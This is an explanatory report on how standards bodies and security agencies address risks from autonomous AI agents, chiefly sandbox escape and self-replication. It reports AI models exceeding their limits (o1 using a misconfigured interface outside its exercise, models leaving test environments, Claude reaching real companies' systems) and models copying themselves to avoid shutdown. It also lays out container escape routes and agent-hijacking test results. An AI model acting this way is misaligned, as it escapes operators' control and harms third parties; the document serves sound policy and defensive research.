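# Autonomous AI agents as a risk category in standards: sandbox escape, self-replication and how to govern them

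## Background: AI agents, sandboxes and what standards do

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps and change things outside the conversation. A chat-style model only produces text, images or sound, and a person decides whether to use them. Standards bodies and security agencies have begun to write separate texts for agents. Two of the risks under discussion are sandbox escape and self-replication. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an operator runs an agent. The agent escapes when it gains access beyond the sandbox's technical boundary, as happened in an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. An AI system self-replicates when it installs and starts a working copy of itself on another computer.

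### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model can respond with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can involve hundreds of tool calls for one request, and it ends when the model returns a message for the user without another tool call.

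The model therefore never opens a file itself. Every action passes through the harness, which can block it, record it or hold it for a person's approval. The harness also supplies the model's memory. Codex resends the whole history with each request and replaces it with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model to process at once.

Tool results enter the same prompt as the user's instructions, so an outsider can steer an agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that it will read. This is called agent hijacking. Codex labels messages by role to show how much weight the model should give them, but these labels do not technically prevent hijacking.

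Suppose a booking program fails on 29 February, and a user asks an agent to fix the bug in the program's code repository, the shared folder that holds its source code. The task might run as follows.

| Step | What the harness runs | What the agent can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | A search through the code | Any file that the search tool may read, including settings files that sometimes hold passwords |
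| Reproduce it | The project's tests | Processor, memory and temporary files; the tests are themselves programs, usually written by other people |
| Install a missing library | A download from a public package registry | The network, and a stranger's code, which may run during installation |
| Correct the date function | An edit to one file | Everything in the project folder that the agent may write to, the tests included |
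| Check and submit the change | The tests again, then an upload to the shared repository | The user's login, and through it colleagues' copies and automatic build systems |

The user asked only for the edit, but the agent needs the other steps to do it well, and two of them reach computers that belong to someone else. Which steps it takes also depends on which tools the user has connected. Codex's sandbox covers only its command-line tool, as Bolin notes. A tool the user adds from an outside server has to enforce its own limits.

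Harnesses change along with the models inside them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and warns that those assumptions go stale as models improve. For example, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it neared the limit of its prompt length. A rule that describes an agent by its 2025 harness may also go out of date as models improve.

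### Sandboxes and their openings

Engineers build sandboxes from several layers. At the level of a single process (one running program), the operating system can block writing outside certain folders or opening network connections. Codex prompts describe limits like these to the model and include instructions on when to ask the user before running a command, but the operating system enforces the limits.

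A container gives a group of processes their own view of files and network. From inside, it resembles a separate computer, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A flaw in the kernel can break the isolation, and so can a careless setting that gives the container access to part of the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an agent that took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the program that simulates the hardware. Intermediate designs include Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly, and gVisor, which places an extra kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host.

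The kind of sandbox an agent gets depends a good deal on who runs it. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report that the very large providers typically use microVMs or extra kernels, while much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own machines use standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility. The surveys they draw on list more than 200 weaknesses across container software. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran its own escape tests with each container inside a virtual machine and the harness outside both, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine.

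Network rules are a separate layer that determines which addresses the agent can reach. An agent in a flawless virtual machine with an open internet connection can send out confidential data or log in to somebody's server without escaping the virtual machine.

A sandbox with no connections makes most agents useless. In the example above, the tests will not run without the missing library, and libraries are stored in public registries on the internet. Operators therefore allow some access, commonly through an intermediary server that fetches packages and refuses all other requests. This blocks most of the internet, but the agent can reach the intermediary, which may have flaws of its own and has wider network access than the agent. Shared folders and stored logins create the same problem. In ordinary computer security, an intruder must first find a way to run code on the target machine. Marchand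 and colleagues point out that an agent's operator grants this ability from the start, so security depends only on whether the sandbox contains the agent.

### Weights and what a running copy needs

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, stored in one or more large files. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

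Copying an agent is different from copying a model. In Codex, for example, the harness runs on the user's computer and OpenAI publishes its code, but the model's weights stay on OpenAI's servers. The harness calls the model over the internet at every turn of the loop. If an agent copied the harness to a second computer, the copy could keep calling the same model through a valid account until OpenAI closed the account.

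A copy that does not depend on the developer needs the weights, a harness to run the loop, and hardware with enough memory. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up 240 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 60 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the compressed version, but the full version needs several such chips, and a typical laptop can hold neither. To continue the original's task, the copy also needs the stored history, because the model does not store it.

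### How standards come about and what force they have

A technical standard sets out requirements or methods that interested parties have agreed on through a formal procedure. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. National bodies such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain and SAC in China supply its officers and experts. The committee had links with more than 80 other committees and organisations when ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) described its work. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also writes standards and has a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents.

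The procedures differ in detail, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* identifies six shared stages. The first is a proposal, which has to show a need for the standard. Experts then write a draft. At ISO, all national members have three months to comment and vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Otherwise it goes back to the committee.

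The corresponding organisations in Europe are CEN and CENELEC, which set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requests to support EU law. The Commission does not write the standard, but it sends observers and reviews the outcome.

In 2024 the average harmonised standard took 6.1 years to go from request to legal recognition, according to CEN-CENELEC. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which will matter for any risk that the Act covers, was still a draft out for comment in May 2026. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut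 the average to about four years, which is still longer than the command-line version of Codex has existed.

*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that technology companies dominate the European committees that draft standards and so write the rules for their own products. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply to her inquiry, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It added that a central role for industry was reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

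The questionnaire does not settle the matter. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. The group also demanded that consultants name their clients, and a count that includes "independents" does not show who those clients are. A headcount doesn't measure influence either, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for consumer groups, trade unions and similar organisations to contribute. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman sided with the complainants at least on openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her request.

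Who sits on these committees matters because of a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under EU law, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, provided the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees then has to prove that the product does not meet those requirements.

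So far the AI Act has one example. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The legal effect had to wait for the Commission to cite the standard in the Official Journal, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes. The presumption covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and does not establish whether a particular sandbox can contain an agent.

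A company must comply with the law, but it does not have to follow a harmonised standard to prove that it does. Delays to these voluntary standards can still change the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, in part because the standards were not ready.

A code of practice has less force than a harmonised standard. Companies sign the EU's code for general-purpose models, which most agents run on, to show how they meet the Act. Signing brings no presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for these models, according to European Parliament Research. Agency guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and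 Technology (NIST), is voluntary unless a contract, a purchasing rule or a law requires it.

### Risk categories, risk factors, capability and propensity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO generally defines it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in a management standard those objectives are the organisation's. If an agent escapes and damages a stranger's server without harming its operator, that is a risk in the Act's sense, but in ISO's sense it is a risk only if the operator has made the stranger's safety one of its objectives. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, as a basis for Article 17 of the Act, partly because the two concepts of risk did not match.

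A risk category is a group of systems or harms to which a text applies the same requirements. The AI Act's "high-risk" class, for example, includes AI for hiring and for law enforcement, which have little in common technically. A risk factor is a circumstance that makes harm more likely or more severe without being a harm itself, such as a password stored in a folder that an agent can read.

Capability is what a system can do when told to try. Marchand and colleagues measured one capability by placing models in containers, telling them to get out, and counting a success whenever a model read a particular file on the host. Large models reliably succeeded when the container had common configuration mistakes.

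Propensity is what a system tends to do without being told. The same team recounts an episode from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its model o1, which had to find a hidden piece of text in a hacking exercise. The model found a misconfigured management interface on the computer hosting the test and used it to read protected files. Nobody had asked it to go outside the exercise. A single episode shows that such behaviour occurs, but propensity is a rate, so a tester has to count how often a model does this across many tasks that give it the chance.

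## Why standards bodies treat agents separately, and which risks they name

Standards bodies and security agencies give similar reasons for writing separate texts about agents. An agent acts on real systems, holds permissions, runs for hours with little supervision, and may follow instructions from an outsider who has hijacked it. It can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Their texts deal mostly with identity, permissions and hijacking. Few name self-replication, and sandbox escape rarely appears as a separate risk.

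### The reasons given

A wrong answer from a chat-style model does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may delete a file before anyone reads its report. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which opened the US agency's consultation in January, covers only systems whose actions can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

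An agent needs permissions to make such changes, and those permissions make it worth attacking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It illustrates the risk with an invented company that lets an agent handle its purchasing and, to avoid delays, gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through the agent changes contracts and approves payments. This sets off no alarms, and the logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. Security engineers call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

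Agents are also hard to supervise. They could already work for hours on their own in February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, and they can do more in that time than a person can check. The Five Eyes agencies add that an agent may start sub-agents or pass tasks along in ways its operator does not see. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, Mallah (2026) argues that supervision also weakens over the years. Staff who no longer do a job themselves lose the skill to notice failures or take over, so an organisation can keep the formal right to shut an agent down but be unable to do so.

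An agent can cause harm through steps that look harmless. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Mallah describes a slower version, in which an agent with legitimate access gathers data and logins through a series of actions that are each permitted. Ordinary access controls check one request at a time, so they cannot detect when the requests add up to something the operator would have refused.

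These arguments rest mostly on how agents are built and use invented cases as illustrations, but a few real incidents support them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, tied entries in its list for agents to events such as EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made an AI assistant leak data. Among these reasons, hijacking is the one for which NIST has published its own measurements.

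### What the hijacking tests measured

The measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests with AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing a planted instruction to do something else. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the planted task.

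CAISI's agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random part of the office tasks to develop the attacks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was written for. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know much about the system.

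The two measurements used the same model and differed only in the attacks. If a standard had required agents to pass a fixed, public test, that test would have produced the 11% figure.

CAISI also added planted tasks with more serious consequences. In one, the agent had a command line in a container that represented the user's computer, and the planted instruction was to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An agent that does this lets an outsider run code of their choice inside its environment, and how far the outsider gets from there depends on the sandbox.

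Average success rates don't show how attacks differ in frequency of success and potential damage. CAISI reported results for five planted tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. On a single try, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The malicious download had a high success rate, while stealing the files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a stray email. Because a model's output varies from run to run, CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%. That figure is closer to what an attacker who can freely resend the same email would achieve.

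A later contest covered more models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how the security company Gray Swan invited the public to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Some of the agents wrote code, and some operated a computer's screen and keyboard. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against every model.

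That works out at more than 19,000 attempts per model. With so many attempts, a single success is easy to get, and it shows that none of the models was immune, but not how often a typical attack works. The comparison between models is more useful to anyone writing a standard. Attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were also likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester who uses attacks developed on a less resistant model may therefore miss the vulnerabilities of a more resistant one.

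The percentages are out of date, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old. But the cause persists in Codex, which still puts tool results into the same prompt as the user's instructions. The tests don't measure how an agent behaves when nobody has hijacked it, including how often it would leave its sandbox on its own.

### What counts as an agent

Agentic AI has no widely accepted definition, as OWASP notes in AIVSS, its scoring system for the security risks of agents. The definitions in use differ in which products they cover. A chatbot that can search the web and a coding agent that works on a repository overnight unattended illustrate the differences.

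*LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as "an autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions". ITU-T Study Group 17, the ITU's committee for security standards, sent the definition in a June letter to the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Under this definition, an agent acts "on behalf of users", "often" by calling on tools or other agents, and reasoning by a model, typically a large language model, drives its behaviour.

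The coding agent clearly meets this definition. The chatbot arguably does too, because it works out what the user wants to know, runs a search with an external tool and returns a result. Only the word "autonomous" could exclude it, and the definition sets no threshold for autonomy. The phrase "on behalf of users" creates a different problem. If an agent installed a copy of itself on a stranger's server and the copy kept running without a user, the copy would fit the definition poorly, even though it is the kind of agent people worry about when they discuss self-replication.

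NIST's request for information describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", another name for the harness, which gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The agent is thus the combination, and testing the model alone would not test it. NIST limits its questions to lasting changes outside the system and excludes chatbots "not orchestrated to act autonomously". This scope covers the coding agent, which edits and uploads files, but not a chatbot that only reads web pages. Leaks are a borderline case, because it is debatable whether sending out a confidential document counts as a lasting change.

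The Five Eyes agencies emphasize agents' independence. They describe systems that pursue loosely specified objectives, make long-term plans and run "without continuous human intervention". Their description covers a coding agent that works overnight but not a chatbot that waits for the next question.

OWASP's definition in AIVSS is stricter. It describes systems capable of "autonomously defining and pursuing goals", which also plan, use tools and draw on memory. The coding agent received its goal from the user, so it qualifies only if dividing the task into smaller goals counts as defining them. A literal reading would therefore exclude one of the most common uses of agents. OWASP calls this a working definition, meant to be functional, not exhaustive.

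The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, written by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, uses six levels of autonomy instead of a yes-or-no test, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. At L0 a person controls the system directly, and at L5 the user only observes. The chatbot belongs near the bottom of this scale and the overnight coding agent near the top, where the profile calls for stronger oversight. Assigning a level is still difficult, because the same coding agent would rank lower if a person approved each command.

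*Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework has no separate definition of agentic AI and covers agents under its definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy".

NIST's test of whether an agent can make lasting changes outside its own system works best for sandbox escape and self-replication. An agent that installs a copy of itself on another computer makes such a change, and an escape usually matters because of the changes it makes possible. Neither risk depends on how far ahead the agent plans or who chose its goal.

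### Texts from NIST, the ITU and ISO

NIST's request for information, published on 8 January 2026 and open for comment until 9 March, set no requirements. It asked about three groups of risks that come from the model, and set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms. In the first group, an attacker feeds the model harmful data during training or while it is in use. The second is backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone deliberately built into a model. The third covers models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens the security of data or systems, for instance because they follow an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose.

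An agent that leaves its sandbox without being hijacked belongs in that last group, but the request mentions neither sandbox escape nor self-replication. Its approach separates the flaw in the container, an ordinary software weakness that NIST set aside, from the agent's decision to use that flaw, which is the new part. The request does ask how operators could limit the environment in which an agent acts and undo unwanted actions. NIST also excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, such as a criminal directing an agent to break into other computers.

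The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed on 17 February. NIST justified it largely on commercial grounds, arguing that few companies will adopt agents they cannot trust or connect to one another's systems. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. Its output will include voluntary guidelines and security evaluations, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The programme's description mentions neither sandbox escape nor self-replication.

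Study Group 17 has the largest programme. In June 2026 it had 25 work items on agents, 17 of them added at that month's meeting. Six items cover identity, meaning how an agent proves who it is, whom it represents and what it may do. Others cover agents in telephone networks and public health services, the data that agents process, and the calls they make to tools and other agents.

Some of the items come closer to the two risks. A planned security framework for autonomous agents includes protection while they run. A planned technical report on the agent software OpenClaw lists threats such as data theft and privilege escalation, in which a program gains more rights than its operator gave it. Another planned report would cover "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours", using evidence from the safety documents that developers publish with their models. None of the published scopes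 mentions sandbox escape or self-replication, but each is only a few sentences long, so the finished texts could go further.

The work is also at an early stage. The group approved none of its agent items in June. It moved one text, X.2211, into the formal approval procedure, and that text sets security requirements for AI systems in general (ITU, 2026). A new focus group is to prepare common terms, methods for establishing identity and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents. When ITU (2026) announced the focus group in July, its examples of new risks were agents that impersonate people or organisations and agents that take unauthorised actions across connected systems.

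The joint ISO and IEC committee SC 42 has been working on ISO/IEC 42105, guidance for human oversight whose draft went to a vote in November 2025. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the text sets no requirements and does not cover systems made up of several agents. This omission matters when agents pass work to each other, because a person who approves the final result may never have seen the steps in between.

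### Where the two risks appear

The Five Eyes guidance divides the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from decisions made during set-up, such as checking permissions once at the start and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected ways, including agents that mislead their operators.
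- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one failure can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent did something or who is responsible.

An escape could fall under several of these, but the agencies do not name it as a risk. They recommend sandboxes for testing an agent before use and for limiting what it can do during the first phase of deployment. They also tell operators to test regularly whether an agent can get past safeguards such as communication barriers and monitors. Such a test could reveal an ability to escape, but the agencies do not explain how to run one or what result would be acceptable.

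Self-replication does not appear either. The agencies warn of a "rogue" agent that spreads malicious plans to other agents in the same system. This spread passes instructions between agents that are already running and needs no new copy of an agent. The difference affects the remedy, because blocking messages between agents would stop the plans from spreading but would not remove a copy running elsewhere.

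The Berkeley profile, published in February 2026, goes furthest. Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity designed it as an extension of NIST's framework. PPC Land reports that the profile treats loss of control as its most severe risk category. The category includes behaviour that undermines shutdown or containment, which in substance covers sandbox escape, and "self-proliferation", in which agents function independently and obtain resources. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) also counts self-replication among the risks the profile identifies. It endorses the profile's advice to treat agents as untrusted but finds the proposed controls too weak.

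OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications places self-replication under a broader heading, "Rogue Agents", the last of its ten entries. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises this entry as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their goals, collude, self-replicate or take over workflows. The entry therefore covers both agents under an attacker's control and agents that went wrong by themselves. Sandbox escape has no heading of its own, and the closest is unexpected code execution. AIVSS uses a different list of ten risks, and one of its examples presents sandbox escape as a consequence of hijacking, in which an attacker manipulates an agent into running code that bypasses the sandbox.

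*Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (giovannicoletta, 2026) summarises Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI together with the Berkeley profile and others, and names erroneous actions, bias, security breaches and system disruption as the key risks. The combined summary includes neither sandbox escape nor self-replication, and it is not detailed enough to show what Singapore's framework contains on isolation. A separate research agenda, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk and a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

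The European Union named self-replication before any of these bodies did. Recital 110 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes models making copies of themselves among the risks that may come from the most capable general-purpose models. It also mentions the effects of tool use. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the EU's code of practice for such models covers four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication as a possible cause.

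Both EU texts attach the risk to the model and its developer, but a different company may supply the tools and harness a copy needs.

| Text | Status | Force | Names sandbox escape? | Names self-replication? | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST request for information | Comments closed in March 2026 | None, a consultation | No, but asks how to limit an agent's environment | No | Case studies and methods for assessing agents |
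| NIST Agent Standards Initiative | Began in February 2026 | Voluntary guidelines planned | No | No | None set in the programme description |
| ITU-T Study Group 17, 25 work items | In development; no agent item approved in June 2026 | Voluntary once approved | Not in the scopes | Not in the scopes | One item is to cover evaluation methods |
| Berkeley profile | Published in February 2026 | Voluntary | In substance, as undermining containment | Yes | Attack exercises and realistic tests of dangerous actions |
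| Five Eyes guidance | Published in May 2026 | Advice | No; sandboxes are a control | No | Regular tests of whether an agent can bypass safeguards |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Published in December 2025 | Voluntary | Not as a heading | Yes, under "Rogue Agents" | No test result; AIVSS offers severity scores |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | In force | Explains the Act | No | Yes | None in the recital |
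| EU code of practice, loss-of-control part | Published in July 2025 | Companies choose to sign | No, but includes evading oversight | Yes | Model evaluations |

### Whether agents need rules of their own

One objection to treating agents separately is that an agent is a program that runs on ordinary computers, uses ordinary accounts and communicates over ordinary networks. The Five Eyes agencies accept much of this. They tell organisations to deal with AI security "within established cyber security frameworks" and not as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. NIST describes hijacking as the latest version of an old problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The usual recommendations for agents are also familiar: grant few permissions, isolate programs from one another and keep logs.

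There is also a practical objection: separate rules for agents could leave companies with duplicate controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends adapting NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 so that companies can fit safeguards for agents into their existing procedures.

Sandbox escape partly supports the objection, because engineers correct the configuration mistakes and kernel flaws behind it as they would for any other program.

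Mallah replies that existing security frameworks assume that a system has a fixed set of weak points and that the same input produces the same output, and that these assumptions do not hold for agents. An agent's behaviour can change because of something it reads, with no change to its code. The frameworks also do not settle whose instructions take priority when the user, the developer, the platform and a sub-agent disagree. They do not cover groups of agents that produce results no single agent was designed to produce, so certifying each agent would not show that the group is safe.

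Hijacking is one reason to treat agents separately. Software that treats data as a command is an old problem, and in conventional software a programmer can often prevent it by keeping the two apart. NIST notes that current agents generally require the developer's instructions and outside data to be combined in one input, so this solution does not carry over to them.

The reply is more convincing about testing than about controls. Mallah recommends isolation and limited permissions but does not show that either works differently for agents. However, operators should not assume that an agent in a sandbox will behave like ordinary software. Ordinary software reports an error when a connection is blocked, while an agent may look for another way to finish its task, as o1 did in OpenAI's 2024 tests. Checks that were adequate for ordinary software can therefore be inadequate for agents, which is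 a stronger reason to add agent tests to the existing frameworks than to replace them.

Most of the organisations that answered NIST's request wanted additions of this kind. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks with supplements for agents rather than build a parallel one. This was the position of Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the telecommunications association USTelecom, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

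Wallsten and Lam found that the filings generally treated agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots, usually because agents reason unpredictably, hold delegated authority, keep a memory and take many steps at machine speed. Boston Consulting Group wrote that the security question shifts from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much new text is needed and how demanding it should be.

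Mallah's filing is among the more demanding, although he too wants to extend the existing frameworks. He wants developers to treat advanced agents as untrusted until tests show otherwise, and people without a commercial interest in the product to identify its risks. He says an agent should need a person's approval to start more than an agreed number of further agents, and testers should check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. He cites experiments in which models copied themselves to avoid being shut down, and argues that NIST should treat such results as a baseline rather than a remote possibility. How well the experiments support that argument depends on what the experimenters told the models to do and what access they gave them.

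Trade associations including BSA, TechNet and CTIA asked for voluntary guidance that lets companies choose their methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies.

Several filings argued that training a model well is not enough protection. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted at least one fixed control outside the model to block forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. The identity company Okta asked for agents to have their own digital identities. Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which they said today's agents do not reach. Anthropic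 and Microsoft pointed out that federal incident rules do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, made the request most closely related to sandbox escape. It recommended virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. This recommendation is specific enough for a standard to adopt and an inspector to check.

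Some of these companies sell what they recommend. Wallsten and Lam note that several were promoting their own approach to agent identity, and that others will have to build for whichever design NIST chooses. They saw no immediate danger that one company would write the rules for the rest, since the filings came from many parts of the industry. But they doubt that a voluntary framework will stay voluntary in practice, because courts may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require it.

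## Sandbox escape: how isolation fails and how it is measured

A sandbox fails when an agent can reach something its operator meant to block. The cause can be a flaw in the isolating software, a wrong setting, an excessive privilege, or a permission that also allows something unintended. Researchers test for escape in two ways. SandboxEscapeBench, the container test by Marchand and colleagues, measures whether agents can break out when told to. Anthropic's Siren measures whether agents leave unasked while doing ordinary work in a sandbox with an opening.

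### How boundaries fail

| Failure | What the operator believed | What was true | What should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the isolating software | The container or harness enforces the boundary | A programming error lets code inside reach the host | An update if the flaw is known; a second barrier of a different design if it is not |
| Wrong setting | The agent can reach only its own files and network | The set-up also exposes part of the host, or the internet | A check of the settings before the agent starts, and a separate network filter |
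| Excessive privilege | The agent needs broad rights, and the container will still hold it | Those rights are enough to undo the isolation | A comparison of each right with what the task needs |
| Permission that serves another purpose | The agent will use an approved address or login only for its task | The same address or login also works for other purposes | A check on each request, and permissions that expire with the task |

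Flaws in isolation software are ordinary programming errors. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, confirmed several against the US government's vulnerability database. One was in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use to start containers, and let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. Another let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. That error was in the harness, so checking only the container would have missed it.

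Developers have fixed both flaws, but operators cannot patch a flaw that nobody has found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI models left a test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Only another barrier can stop an agent that exploits such a flaw, and it has to differ from the one that failed, because two containers on the same kernel share the kernel's flaws.

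Isolation can also fail because of a wrong setting, even when the software works as its developers intended. The operator may have shared a host folder with the container, or left the agent able to reach the interface that controls all the containers. Three Claude models entered the systems of three real companies during security tests after a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. A program can check for known mistakes of this sort before each run, so they are the easiest of the four failures to prevent.

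Isolation can fail when an operator deliberately grants an excessive privilege but underestimates what it allows. Linux divides administrator powers into separate rights, and some of these, such as the right to load code into the kernel, let the holder escape a container. Convenience is one reason operators grant too much. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. This failure overlaps with misconfiguration, which is how Marchand and colleagues classify a container that runs with every privilege.

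Permissions that serve a second purpose are the hardest to catch, because every layer may be working as configured. VentureBeat reports a case involving Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with folders on a user's computer. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a file, and the hijacked agent sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own API, whose address the sandbox allowed. To detect this, a filter would have to check whose account receives the data as well as the address.

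Anthropic advises keeping credentials out of the sandbox so that the agent cannot leak them, advice the programmer Willison (2026) quotes approvingly. This works for logins, which software outside the sandbox can add to the agent's requests, but not for documents the agent has to read. PORTICO, another remedy in Rashidi's survey, issues permissions for a single subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. That would help against an agent that reuses an old permission, but it would not have helped in the Cowork case, where the agent needed both the folder and the address while the data was leaving.

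### Whether misusing a permission is an escape

A standard that limits or counts escapes has to decide whether the Cowork case counts as an escape. If an escape means gaining access beyond the sandbox's technical boundary, the case doesn't count, because the agent read a folder the user had shared and contacted an address the sandbox allowed. The user still lost confidential files, as they might have in an escape.

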